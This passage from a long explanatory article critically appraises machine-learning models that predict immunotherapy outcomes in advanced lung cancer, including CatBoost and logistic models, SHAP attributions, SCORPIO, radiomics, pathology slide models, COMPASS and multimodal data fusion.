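| Support vector machine | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Accuracy here is the share of patients the model put in the right group. Of the 48 patients, 26 lived for six months, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 54% accurate. The support vector machine was less accurate than that. For disease control, predicting the same outcome for everyone would have been 52% accurate, and using PD-L1 alone was 56% accurate.

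CatBoost and logistic regression had almost the same AUC for six-month survival, which means that they ranked the patients about equally well. But CatBoost classified 40 patients correctly and logistic regression only 33. CatBoost predicted that 20 patients would die within six months and was right about 17 of them. It missed five of the 22 deaths, while logistic regression missed ten. Much of the difference in accuracy may come from the threshold at which each model switched from predicting survival to predicting death, which a researcher can adjust without changing the model.

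For disease control, CatBoost classified one more patient correctly than logistic regression, which had the higher AUC. With 48 test patients, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The best figures are probably also a little too high, because the group tried five methods on six outcomes with the same 48 people and focused on the three outcomes with the best results.

Logistic regression came close to CatBoost's performance with only 8 to 10 inputs, compared with CatBoost's 27. It should have fallen well behind if complicated combinations of inputs mattered a great deal. It seems more likely that a few inputs provide most of the information and that each one's effect runs mostly in one direction. It's also possible that 432 patients are too few for flexible methods like CatBoost to find subtler patterns, in which case CatBoost should pull ahead as the data grow.

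Another group had reported a similar result in *Machine Learning for Prediction of Immunotherapy Efficacy in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, which studied 298 patients who took immunotherapy after an earlier treatment had failed. The best of eight methods was 69% accurate, almost no better than logistic regression. One of the two strongest predictors in that study was haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, which the Milan model did not use.

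### How SHAP divides up a prediction

A doctor can read the weights of a logistic regression but not the hundreds of trees in a CatBoost model. To see what drove each prediction, the Milan group used SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides all of the difference among the inputs.

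The difficulty is that an input's effect can depend on which others the model already has. SHAP deals with this by borrowing a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a joint profit among partners:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is any group of inputs without i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in this average when i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The formula adds up the weighted changes over every possible S.

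Two inputs have only two orderings, so each weight is ½. Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance of early death for the average patient. For one patient, it predicts 55% given only a high NLR, 60% given only an ECOG grade of 2, and 85% given both.

| Order | Points added by NLR | Points added by ECOG grade |
|---|---|---|
| NLR first | 55 − 40 = 15 | 85 − 55 = 30 |
| ECOG grade first | 85 − 60 = 25 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
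| Average (SHAP value) | 20 | 25 |

The two shares add up to 45 points, the difference between 40% and 85%. With 27 inputs, there are about 67 million groups to consider for each input, so programs use shortcuts or estimates.

SHAP has to estimate what a model would predict without a given input, but most models need a value for every input. A common version of SHAP substitutes values from other patients and averages the predictions. This can create impossible patients when inputs depend on each other. Someone with 6.0 billion neutrophils and 1.5 billion lymphocytes per litre has an NLR of 4. If the program changes only the neutrophil count, to 2.0 billion, the record still shows an NLR of 4 when the true ratio would be 1.3. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's prediction may mean little. The Milan model's inputs included neutrophil count, lymphocyte count and NLR.

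A SHAP value also depends on the average it is measured from. Lundberg and Lee showed that in a model that is a plain weighted sum of independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the patient's distance from the average. In the invented logistic model above, NLR had a weight of 0.2 in the total z. A patient with an NLR of 5 would get a SHAP value of 0 at a hospital where the average is 5, and −0.6 at one where it is 8. The NLR would look favourable at the second hospital, even though the patient and the model are the same. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against using SHAP to compare patients from different subgroups for this kind of reason, and adds that the "average" patient may not resemble anyone doctors typically see.

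### Which inputs mattered most

The Milan group ranked the inputs for the model as a whole by averaging each input's absolute SHAP values over the test patients.

| Rank | Six-month survival, CatBoost | Six-month survival, logistic regression | Disease control, CatBoost | Disease control, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECOG grade | ECOG grade | NLR | Chemotherapy added |
| 2 | NLR | Line of treatment | Chemotherapy added | PD-L1 |
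| 3 | Neutrophil count | Stage | Line of treatment | NLR |
| 4 | Stage | NLR | LDH | Stage |
| 5 | LDH | Tumour type | Age | ECOG grade |
| 6 | Monocyte count | Monocyte count | PD-L1 | Earlier radiotherapy |

NLR and ECOG grade were near the top of almost all the lists of important inputs, and high values of either pushed the prediction towards a bad outcome. LDH was in CatBoost's top six for both outcomes but in neither logistic regression list. PD-L1, the marker that guides treatment in practice, was sixth in CatBoost's list for disease control and in neither list for six-month survival.

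PD-L1 may still matter. It ranked second in the logistic regression model for disease control, which used the same patients and had nearly the same AUC. Two models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs, and SHAP measures only how much each model relied on each input. PD-L1 was also at a disadvantage because about a quarter of its values were estimates and the rest were grouped into three broad bands.

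The absence of PD-L1 from the survival lists is easier to understand, because the ECOG grade predicts early death more directly. The Milan researchers took the high rank of such familiar markers as a sign that the model was trustworthy. The ranking does make gross errors less likely, such as relying on a quirk of record-keeping, but a model can rank the right inputs highly and still make poor predictions.

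### A SHAP value does not show a cause

*Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* reports that SHAP is by far the most common method of its kind in medicine and oncology, but warns that its popularity isn't evidence that it finds causes. A SHAP value describes how a trained model used an input, not what would happen to the patient if that input changed.

Guo, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Peripheral blood biomarkers in PD-1/PD-L1 immunotherapy* that a high neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio (NLR) may reflect an aggressive tumour, a frail patient or long-term suppression of the immune system. The model can use the ratio without distinguishing between these causes because all of them predict a bad outcome. But a drug that lowered the ratio would not necessarily help, because the tumour or the frailty would still be there.

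It is easy to mistake SHAP values for treatment effects when doctors control the inputs. In the Milan model, the absence of chemotherapy and a later line of treatment both pushed predictions towards progression. The researchers inferred that chemotherapy boosts response and that giving immunotherapy first is essential for survival. The SHAP values can't support either claim, because patients on later lines tend to do worse whatever they take, and doctors had judged the 73 patients who had chemotherapy with immunotherapy strong enough for both. Both claims may still be right, but randomised trials such as PERSEE give better evidence because they assign chemotherapy by chance.

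A SHAP value can even point in a direction that makes no causal sense, although the model is working perfectly. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a diabetes test on patients who have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their invented data, 15% of patients have diabetes, and measured blood glucose follows this rule:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate at breakfast + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise

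Two patients each have a glucose level of 139. The first ate 60 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, so the rule gives an expected level of 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. Diabetes is the better explanation, with a probability of about 91%. The second ate 110 grams, which raises the expected levels to 129 and 169. Breakfast alone is now the better explanation, and the probability of diabetes falls below 1%. At a given glucose level, a good model must therefore treat a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This makes the SHAP value for carbohydrate negative, but it does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

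The same thing could happen in lung cancer with steroids, which raise NLR. A model with both inputs might learn that a high NLR is less worrying in a patient on steroids, which would make the steroids appear protective. The 2023 model had no steroid input, so it could not make this adjustment. Abnormal blood fats were also unexpectedly linked to longer survival in a registry of patients on pembrolizumab. Weight loss from advanced cancer can lower blood fats, which may explain the link better than any benefit from the fats.

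Martin and Haufe propose a version of the formula that removes this effect, but researchers must first draw a diagram of what causes what. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about attribution methods in general, and lists mistaken readings from published papers. One is that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value. This is wrong even though it is a claim only about the model. In the two-input example above, NLR's SHAP value of 20 points was its share of the difference between the patient's prediction and the average patient's. A one-unit change in NLR might move the prediction by 1 point or not at all.

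Doctors may find these mistakes hard to avoid. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who reads SHAP values intuitively, and shows that such readings depend on assumptions about the model that may fail when the model is complex. It proposes giving each explanation a card that states whether those assumptions hold.

### A larger Italian study

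The Milan group has since moved to a much larger data set. *APOLLO 11 Project, Consortium in Advanced Lung Cancer Patients* (Prelaj, Ganzinelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of Italian lung cancer centres that pool patient records and keep stored samples in a shared "virtual biobank". Each centre still owns its data. In 2025 the network reported results for 1,031 patients with stage IIIB to IV disease at six institutions, again using only clinical and laboratory data.

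This time the researchers also predicted survival time directly. One of the two leading methods was a version of the Cox model. Like logistic regression, it adds up weighted inputs, but the total raises or lowers the patient's risk of dying at any given moment compared with other patients. It can also use patients whose data are censored. The other method averaged many survival trees. Both reached a C-index of 0.70 in cross-validation and 0.68 on the test set, so they put about two-thirds of comparable pairs of patients in the right order. The trees still did no better than the Cox model, even with more than twice as many patients as in 2023.

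The researchers reported an AUC of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.78 for predicting survival of 24 months or more, which the 2023 models had predicted poorly. The accuracy, unlike the AUC, is hard to judge without knowing what share of patients lived that long. If 25% did, a model that predicted death within 24 months for every patient would have had an accuracy of 0.75.

The SHAP results partly matched those from 2023. A poor ECOG grade, spread to the liver or bones, fluid around the lungs, squamous histology and negative PD-L1 were associated with a higher risk of death. The main signs of long survival, which did not include PD-L1, were a good ECOG grade, younger age, a high lymphocyte count and a low NLR.

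The network's testing plan is also clearer than I3LUNG's. The researchers intend to train a final model on all the retrospective patients, then test it on patients who join later.

### SCORPIO

The best-known model of this type, SCORPIO, covers many cancers. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Mount Sinai, both in New York, published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The name stands for "Standard Clinical and labOratory featuRes for Prognostication of Immunotherapy Outcomes", according to NCI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model “SCORPIO” Uses Blood Test to Predict Immunotherapy Benefits*. SCORPIO uses basic facts such as age, sex and body mass index, along with two standard blood panels, the complete blood count and the metabolic panel (salts, proteins, and liver and kidney function). It needs no tumour sample. It is an *ensemble*, meaning that it combines the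 predictions of several methods, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *New AI Tool Uses Routine Blood Tests To Predict Immunotherapy Response*. The same article reports that several of the researchers have applied for a patent.

SCORPIO stands out for the scale of its testing. HealthDay's *AI Can Reliably Predict Efficacy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* reports that the researchers trained it on 1,628 patients with 17 types of cancer, then tested it on 2,511 others from the same centre, 4,447 patients from ten phase 3 trials and 1,159 patients from Mount Sinai. That is about five test patients for every training patient, whereas the Milan group had one test patient for every nine training patients.

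In the two test sets from Memorial Sloan Kettering, SCORPIO's median time-dependent AUCs for survival were 0.763 and 0.759. A time-dependent AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a patient who had died by a given time, such as 12 months after treatment began, than to one who was still alive. The researchers calculated it at several times and took the median. SCORPIO predicted clinical benefit less well, and Malik reports AUCs of 0.714 and 0.641. Survival depends heavily on how ill a patient already is, which blood tests reflect well, but they are a less direct guide to how the tumour will react to a drug.

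Reynolds reports in *Can AI Help Predict Which Cancer Patients Should Be Treated with Immunotherapy?* that SCORPIO's performance in predicting survival ranged from 72% to 76% across all the groups. These figures are presumably AUCs, not percentages of correct predictions. If so, the model lost little accuracy outside the hospital that built it. It did better in ordinary patients than in trial participants, which Diego Chowell, who led the study, attributes to the variety of patients and treatments in the training data. But the gap might have appeared with any training data, because trial participants are mostly fairly fit, and they are harder to rank than a group that ranges from fit to very ill.

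SCORPIO's results don't show how well it would do in lung cancer alone. Survival differs widely between cancers, so mixing them can inflate the AUC, just as mixing lines of treatment can. LORIS, a similar model from 2024, has a separate version for NSCLC. It is a logistic regression, and the version for all cancers uses six inputs: the number of mutations in the tumour, earlier drug treatment, the blood protein albumin, NLR, age and cancer type. *Artificial intelligence for optimization of immunotherapy* gives its AUC as 0.75 across cancers and 0.74 for the NSCLC version, with a margin of error from 0.68 to 0.80. SCORPIO's developers left out the mutation count because it requires gene sequencing, which is expensive and which many hospitals can't offer.

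Eytan Ruppin, who helped to develop LORIS, told Reynolds that predictions from routine blood tests may be reaching a plateau because tumours are complicated. A logistic regression with six inputs, an ensemble tested on thousands of patients and the Italian model for long survival all have AUCs of about 0.75, which is consistent with a plateau, though the figures come from different patients and outcomes. If the blood tests themselves limit the predictions, a better algorithm will not help much, and further gains would have to come from data about the tumour.

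## How CT scans, tissue slides and gene data become model inputs

CT scans, tissue slides and genomic data need more processing than an age or a blood count before a model can use them. A chest scan contains tens of millions of numbers, which mean little individually, so software first has to condense them into a much shorter list. It is unclear how the I3LUNG team did this for its 2026 models, but some members have published an earlier CT study and a slide model, and other groups have described similar methods in detail.

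### Measuring a tumour on a CT scan

A CT scan is a three-dimensional grid of small blocks called voxels. Each voxel has a number that measures how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. Air is about −1,000, water is 0, and a solid tumour is usually a little above 0. *Radiomics* means calculating many measurements, or features, from these numbers.

*Integrating radiomics and real-world data to predict immune checkpoint inhibitor efficacy* (Provenzano, Favali and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Milan group used radiomics on 375 patients with advanced NSCLC who took a checkpoint inhibitor. For each patient, one radiologist outlined the main tumour in the lung with semi-automatic software. The radiologists did not outline tumours elsewhere in the body, although 86% of the patients had distant metastases. The software then converted every scan to voxels of one cubic millimetre, put the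 intensities on a common scale and calculated 107 features of the outlined region.

Fourteen of these describe size and shape. Sphericity, for example, compares the tumour's surface with that of a ball of the same volume:

sphericity = ∛(36πV²) ÷ A

V is the tumour's volume and A is its surface area. A ball scores 1, a cube scores 0.81, and a tumour with spikes reaching into the lung scores lower than a round one. Another 18 features, such as the average and spread, describe the intensities without regard to position.

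The remaining 75 describe texture, which depends on how the intensities are arranged. For example, a square of 16 voxels might have eight dark and eight light. If the dark voxels fill the left half, only 4 of the 24 pairs of adjacent voxels differ in shade, whereas all 24 differ in a chessboard pattern. The average intensity is the same in both cases, so only a texture feature can distinguish the two patterns.

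Many scan features measure nearly the same thing. The Milan group dropped 75 of the 107 because each had a correlation above 0.8 with another feature. In cross-validation, the scan features alone predicted all three outcomes studied less well than clinical data did. For 24-month survival, the AUC was 0.68 with scan features and 0.74 with clinical data.

The scan feature that mattered most for that outcome was *large area emphasis*. To calculate it, software groups touching voxels of the same shade into patches, squares the number of voxels in each patch and averages the squares. A tumour of 16 voxels scores 64 if it has two patches of eight, and 4 if it has eight patches of two. High scores pushed the prediction towards long survival. Provenzano and colleagues speculate that these tumours are more varied inside and attract more immune cells, but large patches of a single shade could just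 as well indicate a uniform tumour. The score also tends to rise with tumour size, because a bigger tumour has room for bigger patches. In four example patients from the paper, it ranged from about 19,000 to 36 million.

### Features from a pretrained network

Handcrafted features capture only what someone thought to measure. Researchers can instead use a neural network already trained on a large collection of images. Its first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. Researchers feed a new scan into the network and use the numbers from one of its last layers as features. Fitting a small model to these features requires data from far fewer patients than training a whole network.

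*Pixels to Prognosis* (Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on 876 patients with NSCLC from five European hospitals. The researchers cut a 50-millimetre cube around each patient's largest tumour, and a pretrained network turned each cube into 4,096 numbers. The 604 training patients were too few to support a weight for each number, so the researchers used principal component analysis to replace correlated numbers with a few combinations that keep most of the variation. They then fitted a Cox model to those combinations.

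These were the scores for predicting overall survival in the 272 test patients:

| Input | C-index |
|---|---|
| Tumour volume alone | 0.63 |
| Handcrafted texture features | 0.67 |
| Pretrained network, 50 mm cube | 0.66 |
| Pretrained network, 96 mm cube | 0.51 |
| Pretrained network, 128 mm cube | 0.65 |
| Cancer stage | 0.67 |

The network did no better than handcrafted texture features, and neither did better than cancer stage, which oncologists already know. Mali and colleagues describe the network's features as stable across cube sizes, but the middle size's score of 0.51 seems inconsistent with that. The patients had cancers of all stages, and only about a third were recorded as stage IV. Some of the scan models' success may therefore come from telling early cancers from advanced ones, which would be of little use in I3LUNG.

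A smaller study of advanced disease reported much higher figures. In *CT radiomics machine learning for predicting treatment response*, Gigli, Malzone and colleagues (2026) combined handcrafted features with 2,048 from a pretrained network, giving 3,738 per patient. Their AUC for predicting disease control was 0.90 in patients on chemotherapy with immunotherapy and 0.84 in patients on immunotherapy alone. But the first model was trained on only 52 patients, 15 of whom did not respond, and the second on 38. With thousands of features and so few patients, some features will match the outcome by chance.

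Researchers usually guard against this by repeating every step of the analysis inside cross-validation, so that the patients used for scoring don't influence the model. Gigli and colleagues list the steps they handled this way, and feature selection is not among them. Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026), in *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, cite tests on ten public data sets in which selecting features before cross-validation raised the AUC by up to 0.15. The Rome study also required a second scan 12 to 16 weeks after treatment began, which excluded anyone who died before then. The researchers tested their models on patients from a second hospital, but had only 20 for each treatment.

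### Why the same tumour can give different numbers

Unlike blood counts, most radiomic features are not reliably comparable between sites. Researchers measure their stability with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of a feature's variation that comes from real differences between the things scanned. A value of 1 means repeated measurements agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means the variation is almost all noise.

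In one experiment that Pozzi and colleagues review, researchers calculated 93 features on five CT systems. On a single system, 97% of the features were repeatable, but between systems the average intraclass correlation was 0.157 and no feature reached 0.90. In another study, researchers varied the dose, slice thickness and reconstruction settings for scans of the same liver metastases, and only 11% of the features stayed reproducible. Slice thickness had the largest effect. Thicker slices average the tissue over a greater depth, which blurs fine detail and makes the tumour look smoother.

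The features also depend on where the radiologist draws the tumour's edge. If one radiologist outlines a round 30-millimetre tumour and another draws the edge a millimetre further out on every side, the second outline encloses 21% more volume. It also includes a rim of healthy lung, which is mostly air and changes the intensity and texture features. The edge is especially uncertain where a tumour lies against collapsed lung, and the Rome group excluded patients whose tumours they could not separate from it. Researchers can check how much the outline affects the features by outlining some tumours twice. For *Noninvasive differentiation of benign and malignant solid pulmonary nodules*, two radiologists redrew 30 cases after a month, and the researchers kept only features with an intraclass correlation above 0.75. The Milan study had only one outline per scan, so its features could not be checked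 this way.

A review of 481 studies, which Pozzi and colleagues also cite, found that the scanning process causes more variation than the outline does. The most common remedy is a statistical correction called ComBat. It treats each feature value as a sum:

feature value = α + βX + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average, βX is the effect of known patient characteristics, γ is the amount a scanner adds, and δ is how much it scales the patient's own deviation, ε. ComBat estimates γ and δ for each scanner and removes them. Suppose a feature averages 10 at hospital A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 14 at hospital B, with a standard deviation of 4. A patient at B with a value of 18 is one standard deviation above that hospital's average, so the corrected value on hospital A's scale is about 12.

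But hospital B's values may be higher because its patients have larger tumours. ComBat would then remove a real difference, unless X includes tumour size. ComBat also needs scans from a group of patients on each scanner, so it cannot correct the first patient from a new hospital. *Early prediction of immunotherapy efficacy for advanced NSCLC* could not use ComBat because it had no record of which scanner produced each scan.

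I3LUNG's scans came from six centres over about ten years, and radiomics as a whole has not solved the problems this creates. Pozzi and colleagues counted about 19,000 papers on radiomics by May 2026 but found virtually no handcrafted radiomic tools in routine clinical use.

### From a tissue slide to one prediction

A digital slide is too large for a network to process at once. Its label, such as "high PD-L1", applies to the whole patient and doesn't indicate which part of the tissue justifies it. The 2024 I3LUNG slide model, which Prelaj and colleagues presented in a conference abstract, handles both problems using steps that are now common.

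The software first cuts the slide into tiles of 299 by 299 pixels at tenfold magnification. At that magnification a pixel is usually about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, so a tile is about 0.3 millimetres wide. A 15 by 10 millimetre piece of tissue yields about 1,700 tiles.

The next step evens out the colours. Pathologists stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades vary with the laboratory's chemicals and the scanner. If one hospital's slides were more purple and it also had more patients with high PD-L1, a model could learn to associate purple with high PD-L1 and then fail at other hospitals. The team used colour normalisation and a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. Typically, one network recolours tiles until the other can no longer identify which hospital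 they came from.

A pretrained network then converts each tile into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its appearance. It learned to do this by *self-supervised* training, which needs no labels from a pathologist. In a typical exercise, a network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one tile and different vectors to unrelated tiles. Another model picks out the tumour areas so that later steps can focus on them.

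The last step combines hundreds or thousands of tile vectors into one prediction. *Multiple instance learning* is the general name for learning from a group of items when only the group has a label. The simplest approach would average the vectors, but a small, telling area would then disappear among the others. The I3LUNG team used attention-based multiple instance learning, which takes a weighted average. In the standard version, a small network gives tile k a relevance score sₖ, and a formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

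aₖ = e^(sₖ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

slide vector = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here hₖ is the vector of tile k and aₖ is its weight. Take an invented slide with three tiles, each described by only two numbers:

| Tile | Vector | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour with many immune cells | (0.8, 0.1) | 2 | 0.67 |
| Tumour with few immune cells | (0.4, 0.5) | 1 | 0.24 |
| Scar tissue | (0.0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.09 |

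The weighted sum is (0.63, 0.27), whereas a plain average would be (0.40, 0.50). Suppose the final step is a logistic regression with z = −1 + 3 × first number − 1 × second number. The weighted sum gives z = 0.62, or a 65% chance of high PD-L1. The plain average gives z = −0.3, or a 43% chance, so the two methods classify the patient differently.

Training adjusts the relevance scores and the final regression together until the slide-level predictions fit the known labels, without anyone marking which tiles are relevant. The weights can also be used to map the areas that counted most, although a high weight doesn't show whether a tile raised or lowered the prediction.

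#### What the I3LUNG slide model predicted

The team trained the model on 401 patients from four of the five centres with slides and held out the fifth, which had 73 patients. To choose the settings, they trained on three of the four centres and scored the model on the remaining one, repeating this until each centre had been scored. This is a stricter test than mixing patients from all the hospitals, because a model that relies on the colours of one laboratory's slides will do badly on slides from another.

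The AUC was 0.70 for telling high PD-L1 (50% or more) from lower levels, and 0.68 for telling any PD-L1 (1% or more) from none. It is unclear from the abstract whether these figures come from the held-out centre. If they do, the sample is small, and the margin of error around the 0.70 would run from roughly 0.57 to 0.83. The model is not accurate enough to replace the PD-L1 stain, though Prelaj and colleagues call it "rapid and generalizable".

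The model also predicted PD-L1 status rather than patient outcomes, so even a perfect version would only reproduce a test that weakly predicts response to immunotherapy. The result shows that PD-L1 status is partly reflected in the tissue's visible structure, which makes it plausible that slides contain other information about the immune response.

### Path-IO, a slide model trained on survival

Researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston trained a slide model, Path-IO, directly on patients' outcomes and presented it at the April 2026 meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). According to the abstract reprinted in Audio Journal of Oncology's *AI “Pathomics Platform” Selects Immunotherapy, Predicts Outcome* (2026), the model first sorts the tissue into eight types: tumour, immune cells, supporting tissue, dead tissue, blood vessels, bronchi, normal lung and background.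 A second module then calculates a risk score for each patient. Pathologists can check the tissue sorting by eye, which they can't do with a tile vector.

The study included 797 patients from MD Anderson who took checkpoint inhibitors for metastatic NSCLC. For external validation, it used another 280 from the Mayo Clinic, the French hospital Gustave Roussy and a phase 3 trial of squamous lung cancer. AACR's *A Deep Learning Pathomics Platform May Help Predict Response to Immunotherapy* (2026) gives these C-indices:

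| Outcome | Patients | PD-L1 | Path-IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | Discovery cohort | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Overall survival | Test cohort | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Progression-free survival | Discovery cohort | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Progression-free survival | Test cohort | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Path-IO outperformed PD-L1 in every comparison, but PD-L1 did no better than chance in the test cohort, which made it easy to beat. Path-IO's own scores were also lower in that cohort, as expected for patients it wasn't trained on. Its C-index of 0.63 for overall survival is below the 0.68 that the Italian network obtained from clinical and blood data, although the patients were different. Adding scans and clinical data raised Path-IO's C-index to 0.75.

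It is unclear which patients made up the "test cohort", because the researchers also divided the MD Anderson patients into discovery and validation sets. The abstract does give a separate hazard ratio for each outside group. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, high-risk patients were dying at twice the rate of low-risk patients. For overall survival, the ratio was 1.78 in the trial, 1.97 at Gustave Roussy and 2.46 at the Mayo Clinic. None of these results is likely to be due to chance alone. The C-index can still be only 0.63 because, even with a hazard ratio of about 2, the two groups overlap a lot.

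MD Anderson's *New platform uses machine learning to predict responses* (2026) describes Path-IO as validated in more than 1,000 patients, but 797 of them came from the hospital that built it. The study was retrospective, and the researchers say they plan a prospective one next. The abstract also presents Path-IO as a way to choose between immunotherapy alone and immunotherapy with chemotherapy, which is harder to establish than a difference in risk.

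### Mutations and gene activity

DNA sequencing, one of two forms of gene data, shows which genes in the tumour are mutated. The simplest way to use this is to give each gene a 1 if it is mutated and a 0 if not. Researchers have studied mutations in *STK11* and *KEAP1*, for example, as possible markers of how patients fare on immunotherapy.

A model can also use the tumour mutational burden, the number of mutations per million letters of DNA. If a test reads 1.2 million letters and finds 12 mutations, the burden is 10. Mutations can produce abnormal proteins that T cells recognise as foreign, so a tumour with more mutations should be easier to attack. But this measure can mislead when T cells cannot get into the tumour, as *Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability* (Liang, Chhuo and colleagues, 2026) points out.

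RNA sequencing measures gene *activity*. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, and the test counts these copies for each gene. The result is a gene-expression profile, a list of more than 15,000 numbers. In the usual "bulk" form, the laboratory grinds up tumour cells, immune cells and blood vessels together in one piece of tissue, so the profile can show whether T cells are present and active, which DNA mutations cannot. However, it doesn't show which cell each copy came from, and Provenzano and colleagues note that such tests are expensive and hard for many hospitals to obtain.

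#### COMPASS

Fifteen thousand gene measurements are far too many inputs for a study of a few hundred patients. COMPASS, a Harvard Medical School model published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2026, handles this by grouping genes according to what biologists already know about them. According to Consultant360's *COMPASS AI Model Predicts Immunotherapy Response*, the model encodes the activity of 15,672 genes and maps it onto 132 signatures, which are sets of genes associated with a cell type or process. It then condenses these into 43 concepts about the tumour and its immune surroundings, and adds a marker for the type of cancer. Because the model uses these concepts to make its prediction, a researcher can see, for example, that a tumour full of immune cells got a poor prediction because its T cells appeared not to work properly.

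COMPASS learned to represent tumours from 10,184 samples covering 33 cancer types. This stage was self-supervised, like the training of the slide networks, so it didn't need data on how patients responded to immunotherapy. The researchers then adjusted the model using 1,133 patients from 16 groups who had taken checkpoint inhibitors. To test it, they left out one group at a time, trained the model on the other 15 and predicted responses in the group left out, as described in ecancer's *AI tool improves prediction of who will respond to cancer immunotherapy drugs*. Its average accuracy was 8.5% higher than the next-best method's.

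When the researchers left all the patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of NSCLC, out of training, COMPASS was 76.5% accurate in them. Predicting "no response" for everyone would have been 69.5% accurate across all 1,133 patients, because only 30.5% responded. The proper comparison would be the share of non-responders among these lung patients alone.

An independent test was much less favourable. In April 2026, Liang and colleagues reported how nine gene-expression models performed on patients who were not in their training data. COMPASS had AUCs between 0.31 and 0.55 on three outside groups, the lowest of which is worse than guessing. Another model, NetBio, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on one group, which the researchers attribute to overfitting because it is retrained on each new set of patients.

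Liang and colleagues included models published by November 2025, so they must have tested an earlier version of COMPASS than the one in *Nature Medicine*. The final version may be better, but the difference is still large. Gene-expression data also have a problem similar to that of CT scans, because laboratories prepare and process RNA differently. The developers call COMPASS an exploratory tool and warn against using it alone to deny anyone immunotherapy.

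Public accounts of the 2026 I3LUNG study do not compare the same model with and without genomic data, so how much the genomic data contributed is unknown. In 2024, Prelaj and colleagues wrote only that they expected genomic and CT data to improve predictions of patient outcomes.

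## How different kinds of data are combined, and whether that helps

A multimodal model combines blood tests, scans, slides and gene data into a single prediction. Researchers call this *fusion*. Early fusion joins the inputs before training, intermediate fusion joins condensed versions of the inputs inside a neural network, and late fusion joins the predictions of separate models. The I3LUNG team used early fusion for its machine-learning models and intermediate fusion for its deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers.

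### One patient, three kinds of fusion

A hypothetical patient has an NLR of 6 and an ECOG grade of 1. The CT scan shows a tumour with a volume of 40 cubic centimetres and a sphericity of 0.6. A pretrained network has reduced the tissue slide to two numbers, 0.63 and 0.27. The aim is to predict the patient's chance of dying within a year.

Early fusion puts all six numbers in one row: (6, 1, 40, 0.6, 0.63, 0.27). A single model then learns from such rows as if every number had come from the same test. A logistic regression would have one weight for each number, for example:

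z = −1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.01 × 40 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.63 + 1 × 0.27 = 0.44

This gives a 61% chance of death. Boosted trees could use the same row and could also learn combinations, such as a large tumour in a patient with a high NLR. But other software must first reduce the scan and the slide to short lists of numbers, and the model can't recover anything that software leaves out.

Late fusion trains a separate model on each kind of data, then combines their predictions. If the clinical model gives this patient a 70% chance of death, the scan model 55% and the slide model 40%, the simplest form of late fusion takes the average, 55%. Each model can use the method that suits its data and train on every patient who has that kind of data. But an average cannot represent cases where the effect of one kind of data depends on another. If the slide model's prediction rises by 30 points, the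 average rises by 10 points, whether the patient's NLR is 2 or 12. If immune cells in the tumour helped only patients with a low NLR, the average would not reflect this.

Intermediate fusion gives each kind of data its own network, which produces a short vector instead of a prediction. The clinical network might turn this patient's data into (0.9, 0.2), the scan network into (0.5, 0.4) and the slide network into (0.3, 0.7). Further layers take all six numbers and produce one prediction. Suppose that 0.9 roughly reflects inflammation and 0.3 reflects immune cells in the tumour. One unit in the next layer might calculate:

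max(0, 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4) = 0.2

This unit raises the predicted risk only when the inflammation value exceeds the immune cell value by more than 0.4. If a patient's inflammation value is 0.2, the unit's output stays at 0 whatever the slide shows, so the effect of the slide depends on the blood tests. Training can also adjust all three networks together, so the scan network, for example, could learn to measure things that the blood tests miss.

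### Many inputs and few patients

Each added kind of data gives the model more inputs but leaves fewer patients with complete data. This makes *overfitting* more likely, where a model learns chance patterns in its training patients that don't recur in new ones. If researchers tested 4,000 scan features unrelated to survival at the usual 5% threshold, about 200 would still appear to be linked to it. A model built on those 200 could fit the training patients very well and do no better than guessing on new patients.

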